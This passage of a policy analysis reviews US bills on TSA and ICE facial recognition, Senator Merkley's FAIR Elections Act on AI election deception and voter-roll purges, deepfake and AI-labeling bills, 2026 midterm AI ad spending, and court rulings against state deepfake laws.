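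The TSA says it already deletes images after checking a passenger's identity, except during limited tests, and that people who decline a scan do not face delays. But the agency can change these policies. In a letter supporting the bill, the ACLU (2025) and three other groups quoted David Pekoske, then head of the TSA, as saying in 2023 that the agency would eventually "require biometrics across the board". The groups also argued that the agency had never shown that scans made travel faster or safer, because luggage checks are the slow part of a checkpoint.

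Airlines, airports and technology companies campaigned against the bill. According to Biometric Update's *Airlines push back against Senate effort to limit TSA facial recognition*, they said returning to manual checks would lengthen lines and force the TSA to move nearly 75 percent of its budget into staffing. They also called the bill a "blanket ban". The ACLU rightly rejected that description, because any passenger could still choose a scan.

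The budget estimate is hard to believe. It assumes the TSA would have to eliminate or severely restrict face scans, and the agency already spends most of its money on staff. A better objection is that asking millions of passengers for consent before each scan takes time, and many would probably not bother to opt in. An opt-out rule with clear notice would be cheaper to run, but passengers who missed the notice would be scanned without their consent.

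Some privacy advocates opposed the bill for a different reason. In *Senate postpones hearing on TSA facial recognition and ID verification* (2025), Papers, Please! welcomed the prospect of ending the TSA's face-recognition services for airlines at bag drops and boarding gates. But it thought writing a new "identity verification" mandate into federal law would do more harm than good.

### How the July 2025 markup failed

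The Senate Commerce Committee planned to mark up the bill on 30 July 2025. Bloomberg Government reported in *Airport Face-Scan Opt-Out Stalls After Travel Industry Pushback* (2025) that Cruz, the committee's chair, removed the bill from the agenda that morning, saying that some members had questions. The American Association of Airport Executives, one of the groups that had asked for a delay, said in its *Airport Alert* (2025) that it had objected to both the original bill and a proposed substitute.

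Cruz was an unlikely person to stop the bill. In November 2024 he had joined Merkley and ten other senators in asking the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general to investigate the TSA's use of facial recognition. Kennedy blamed the TSA. When asked whether it had been raising concerns about the bill, he said, "The short answer is yes; the long answer is hell yes." Unnamed Republicans also told reporters that TSA officials had worked with the airlines to build opposition. These accounts are plausible, but they don't establish how much the TSA's lobbying influenced Cruz.

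Cruz told reporters that the bill could come back and that "it's going to pass", according to Deseret News (2025). Merkley and Kennedy considered attaching it to a law reauthorizing the Federal Aviation Administration, but Congress had passed one in 2024 that runs until 2028. On 1 September 2026, LegiScan still listed the *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* in Cruz's committee, with no action since its introduction. It has not become law, and this Congress has only weeks left.

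### TSA face scans in 2026

The TSA now uses cameras that compare passengers with their IDs at more than 250 airports, according to AARP's *Can You Refuse a Face Scan at the Airport?*, up from about 80 in the summer of 2025. Passengers can refuse the scan, but they have to say so.

PreCheck members can also sign up for Touchless ID, which lets them pass the checkpoint without showing a document. Vidra reports in *TSA Touchless ID Lands at 65 US Airports* that it was available at 15 airports in January 2026 and 65 by June. In September the TSA introduced automated gates that use biometrics, according to Liang's *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (2026). Current practice is therefore almost the reverse of Merkley's bill, because ordinary passengers have to opt out of the standard scan while PreCheck members have to opt in to Touchless ID.

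The inspector general began auditing the TSA's identity checks in January 2025, two months after the senators' letter, and published a summary in September 2026. The detailed findings are classified. The summary reports a "significant weakness" in the protection of passengers' privacy, according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (Cope and Ladun, 2026). A vendor could access and extract images of travelers' passports and driver's licenses without the agency's knowledge, according to *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID images* (Kimery, 2026).

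This undercuts the TSA's assurances, but Merkley's bill might not have prevented it. The bill sets deletion deadlines for biometric data from face scans and expressly lets the TSA scan ID documents. A passenger who refused a face scan could still have had her license image exposed.

### Face scans by immigration agents

In February 2026, Merkley again sought a ban on facial recognition, this time for immigration officers. He is a cosponsor of the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which Markey leads, though Merkley's office calls him a co-leader in *Merkley, Wyden Lead the Charge to Limit DHS’ Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The bill followed reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents were photographing people on the street to identify them.

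People whose faces ICE scans have much less protection than airline passengers. ICE does not let them opt out and keeps the data for 15 years, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), which endorsed the bill.

The ban would apply to ICE and Customs and Border Protection, and would cover facial recognition, voice recognition and other biometric surveillance. It would also forbid officers to use information from "a biometric surveillance system operated by another entity", so they could not avoid the ban by asking someone else to run a search (Ars Technica, *"ICE Out of Our Faces Act" would ban ICE and CBP use of facial recognition*, 2026). The agencies would have to delete the data they already held, and individuals and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties.

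The bill would probably also end border officers' routine face checks of travelers arriving from abroad. These checks verify a traveler's identity, which is much easier to defend than identifying strangers on the street. The bill has not become law, and its original Senate sponsors were all Democrats except Sanders.

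## AI deception in elections and the labeling of AI content

Merkley also leads a bill on AI in elections, the FAIR Elections Act. Congress has considered three remedies for AI deception in elections: banning false content meant to stop people from voting, banning deceptive deepfakes of candidates, and requiring labels that disclose when AI made the content. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that realistically shows something that did not happen. The FAIR Elections Act would ban false content meant to stop people from voting, but it would leave most candidate deepfakes legal and would not require labels on campaign ads.

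### What the FAIR Elections Act would ban

Merkley first introduced the *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act* in July 2024 with four Democratic cosponsors: Alex Padilla of California, Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island and Peter Welch of Vermont. It lapsed in January 2025. On 11 June 2026 he reintroduced it as the *FAIR Elections Act of 2026* (S. 4774) with the same cosponsors. It went to the Rules Committee and has not advanced since.

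The ban would apply to AI-made text, images, audio and video in two cases:

- The content contains materially false information about the time, place or manner of a federal election, or about who is eligible to vote in it.
- The content falsely depicts an election official. The term includes poll workers, volunteers and authorized poll observers.

For false voting information, the government would have to prove that the distributor knew it was false and distributed it to impede or prevent someone from voting. The law would not cover a voter who forwarded a fake notice she believed was real, or a company whose chatbot gave the wrong poll closing time by mistake. For a fake depiction of an election official, the distributor would have to know it was materially false and intend to intimidate or harass an official or to deter someone from voting. News organizations could show the fakes if they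 made clear that the content was false.

Only the attorney general could enforce the ban, by asking a federal court to declare the conduct illegal or order it to stop. The bill contains no fines, damages or criminal penalties. If someone sent out a false voting date on election morning, the Justice Department might get an emergency order by the afternoon, but the order could not restore missed votes. Neither a poll worker targeted by a deepfake nor a state election office could sue under the bill.

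In the best-known American case, thousands of voters received a robocall before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A Democratic operative working for a rival candidate admitted commissioning it, according to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*. The Federal Communications Commission later reached a $1 million settlement with Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls.

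Biometric Update's *US senators propose curbs on AI-generated election deception* treats the robocall as the kind of conduct Merkley's bill would help federal authorities stop, but this is uncertain. Biden was a candidate, not an election official, and telling people to stay home is not in itself a false statement about how to vote. The call did tell voters to save their vote for November, but the Justice Department would have to argue that this falsely implied that nobody could vote in both elections.

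*Merkley, Padilla Lead New Legislation to Protect U.S. Elections* (2024), from Merkley's office, cites robocalls that gave Texans the wrong day for voting in the 2020 primary. The bill describes this kind of lie, but the office did not claim that AI had produced the calls. If a person recorded the message, the bill would not have applied.

### Removing voters from the rolls

The section on voter rolls does not mention AI. It would limit the evidence a state can use to remove someone from its voter list by amending the National Voter Registration Act, a 1993 law that governs how states maintain those lists.

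According to Democracy Docket's *Democrats unveil plan to protect elections from Trump, AI*, Merkley's office started work on the bill after news reports that groups such as True the Vote were pressing officials to cancel hundreds of thousands of voter registrations based on dubious data-mining. Activists use software such as EagleAI to challenge registrations in bulk. Voting rights groups say the tools rely on scraped records, outdated lists and weak matching. Two people can share a name, so a loose match may point to the wrong voter.

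Under the bill, a state could remove a voter or act on a challenge only if it relied on government records and on information the attorney general had approved. The approved information would have to be updated at least monthly and closely match the voter's identity. A first and last name with a driver's license number would be enough, as would a name with a date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number. States could still remove people who had died, had asked to come off the list, or had lost the right to vote because of a criminal conviction.

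The 2026 version keeps the 2024 ban on AI content almost unchanged but adds restrictions on the federal government. At the Trump administration's request, at least 25 states have handed over their voter rolls for checks against a Homeland Security database called SAVE, according to Merkley's office in *Merkley, Padilla Lead Effort to Fight Back Against Voter Suppression*. The government built SAVE to verify whether people qualified for federal benefits, and Democracy Docket reports that checking voter rolls against it has produced thousands of false positives.

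The new text would bar the federal government from comparing its own records with state or local ones to determine who may vote. It would also create a private right to sue, but only for a court declaration or an order to stop. Democracy Docket reported that voters could sue for damages, which the bill does not allow. The Government Accountability Office would have 180 days to report on how accurate the federal checks are and how many eligible voters have been removed because of them.

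This ban may be too broad. Under existing law, states verify some new registrations by checking the last four digits of a Social Security number against federal records, and a court might decide that the bill forbids these checks. The bill also depends heavily on Trump's attorney general, whom its sponsors have reason to distrust. The attorney general would approve the data that states could use and would alone decide whether to act against false AI content.

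Merkley's office did not expect the bill to pass until Democrats regained control of Congress. Padilla is now the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, according to his office's *Padilla, Merkley Seek New Election Safeguards Amid Growing Misuse of AI*, so he is well placed to get the bill a markup once his party controls the Senate. Getting 60 votes is harder, because Republicans who want more checks on voters' citizenship have little reason to support the bill's limits on SAVE. A separate bill on false voting information would probably have a better chance.

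### Bills on candidate deepfakes and labels

On 15 May 2024 the Rules Committee approved two election bills led by Amy Klobuchar, then its chair. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned distributing materially deceptive AI audio, images or video of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. It exempted parody, satire and news broadcasts. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required a disclaimer on political ads substantially created or altered by AI, though not for minor edits such as cropping or color correction, according to MeriTalk.

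Both bills passed by 9 votes to 2, with six Republicans absent. Merkley almost certainly voted for them, though there is no known published roll call to confirm it. Truthdig reported that no Republican supported either bill, and the roster in the Senate Rules Committee's *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023) shows nine Democratic seats on the committee, including Merkley's.

Merkley is not a named sponsor of either bill. The printed text of the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023) lists Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins and Democrats Chris Coons and Michael Bennet as Klobuchar's partners on the deepfake ban. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, backed the disclaimer bill. The full Senate passed neither bill, and both lapsed in January 2025.

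The AI Labeling Act would apply well beyond elections. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Democrats Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced it on 25 June 2026. It revives a 2023 bill by Schatz and John Kennedy, who has worked with Merkley on airport face scans. Companies that provide generative AI would have to put a visible label on AI-made images, video and audio, and embed a machine-readable record of which system made the content and when.

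A revived Senate bill would require large platforms to flag AI-generated content and bar them from removing the labels, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026). Chatbots would have to tell users that they were talking to an AI. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rules. The bill has not become law, and Merkley is not among its named sponsors. He is not known to have put his name to any bill that would require labels on AI content.

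### How the remedies apply to three cases

| Case | FAIR Elections Act | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Labeling bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice gives a false voting date | Banned if the distributor knows it is false and means to stop people from voting | Banned only if the voice is a federal candidate's | A label would not make the false date illegal |
| A candidate delivers a fabricated monologue | Allowed | Banned if materially deceptive, unless it is parody, satire or news | Allowed with a label |
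| An ad contains a harmless AI image | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with a label |

Merkley's approach deals most easily with the false voting date, which is the hardest case for labeling. Someone trying to trick voters is unlikely to add a disclaimer, and a label would not correct the date anyway. Many legitimate calls use synthetic voices, so a voter could know that a computer was speaking and still believe the message.

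*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an ad from the 2026 Senate race in Texas by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate. It showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented speech on God and gender. Talarico accused the campaign of lying. Merkley's bill would not apply, because Talarico was not an election official and the reported speech was not about how to vote. Klobuchar's ban might apply, but Paxton's lawyers could cite the crayon as evidence that the ad was satire. A disclaimer would be easier to require, but it would leave the invented speech in circulation.

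Some AI-generated images are harmless, such as a handshake that a campaign uses in place of stock footage. A label would still tell viewers something true, but if every such image carried one, viewers might stop noticing labels on deceptive ads.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns and outside groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads.

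The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 AI ads by early September, according to its report *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Rogelberg reports that by 11 October the count had reached 220 videos and $137 million in spending, and that more than 70 percent of the videos did not disclose their use of AI. Travis Ridout, the project's co-director, attributed the partisan gap to Republicans' more favorable view of the technology. He also warned that fake ads can influence voters who know they are fake, and can tempt others to stop believing anything.

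These totals include the cost of promoting any ad the researchers identified as made partly with AI, whether it fabricated an opponent's words or only replaced some stock footage, so they do not measure deception. They are also weak evidence about the problem Merkley's bill addresses, since someone spreading a false voting date is more likely to use robocalls or texts than a campaign ad. The growth in AI advertising is a much better argument for Klobuchar's bills than for his. Federal law did not require campaigns to disclose AI use, and Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that Democrats wanted to change that if they retook Congress.

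In July 2026 Merkley's campaign asked supporters to sign a petition titled *I'm working to ban AI in our elections*, but the FAIR Elections Act would not ban AI in elections. Campaigns could still use it to write speeches, make ads, contact voters and attribute invented words to an opponent. The rest of the message is more accurate, but it focuses on mass voter challenges and the SAVE database and doesn't mention deepfakes or false voting dates, the only AI content the bill would ban.

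### The free-speech objection

Republicans on the Rules Committee opposed Klobuchar's two bills mainly as restrictions on speech. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, then the committee's senior Republican, called them "over-inclusive" and said the deepfake ban would restrict unpaid political speech in a way campaign finance law never had, according to Feiner's *Senate committee passes three bills to safeguard elections from AI*. She also thought the states should handle the issue. Mitch McConnell argued that the bills' definitions could cover much more than deepfakes, according to The Hill's *Election-related AI bills test bipartisan support for regulation* (2024).

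The courts have since given that objection considerable support. In 2024 California passed AB 2839, which banned "materially deceptive" election content that was likely to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. Judge John Mendez struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025, but his order protects only Kohls and the other plaintiffs from enforcement.

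In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted political speech based on its content and punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest and cited the New Hampshire robocalls, but he found that California had not shown why defamation law, fact-checking and counterspeech would not work. He also noted that the law let almost anyone who received the content sue, and that nobody could reliably predict which videos would harm a candidate's chances.

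The law exempted parody only if the creator added a disclaimer, and it still failed in court. In many videos the disclaimer would have filled the whole screen, and Mendez concluded that this "would kill the joke".

A second California law, AB 2655, put duties on online platforms. In the *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Mendez blocked it because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. He therefore did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment. That ruling is less of a threat to federal bills, because Congress can change Section 230.

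A labeling rule can also be blocked in court. Montana required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee had altered photos of candidates to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. In September 2026 a federal judge blocked enforcement against the committee and its treasurer, finding that the law discriminated by viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Klobuchar's disclaimer rule would have applied to both positive and negative ads, which avoids part of that problem, but a court could still object to forcing speakers to add a message.

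Merkley's ban on false voting information is much narrower. Mendez suggested that California could limit its law to statements "demonstrably false like the time, date, place, or manner of voting". A court can check an election date without judging anyone's politics. Merkley's bill also requires proof of knowledge and purpose, and it does not let offended viewers sue. Mendez said only that a narrower law might survive, which is encouraging for Merkley's approach but is not a ruling in its favor. A court might also question why the bill bans a lie about election day if a machine wrote it but not if a person did.

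The clause on election officials is more vulnerable. Mendez cited the law professor Eugene Volokh, who distinguishes lies about election procedures from lies about government officials and thinks lies about officials should be immune from liability. Merkley's bill has no exception for parody and does not define "harass". A secretary of state who oversees elections while running for higher office would count as an election official, so the attorney general could sue over an AI video mocking her. The intent requirement would protect many satirists, but an explicit parody exception would protect them better.
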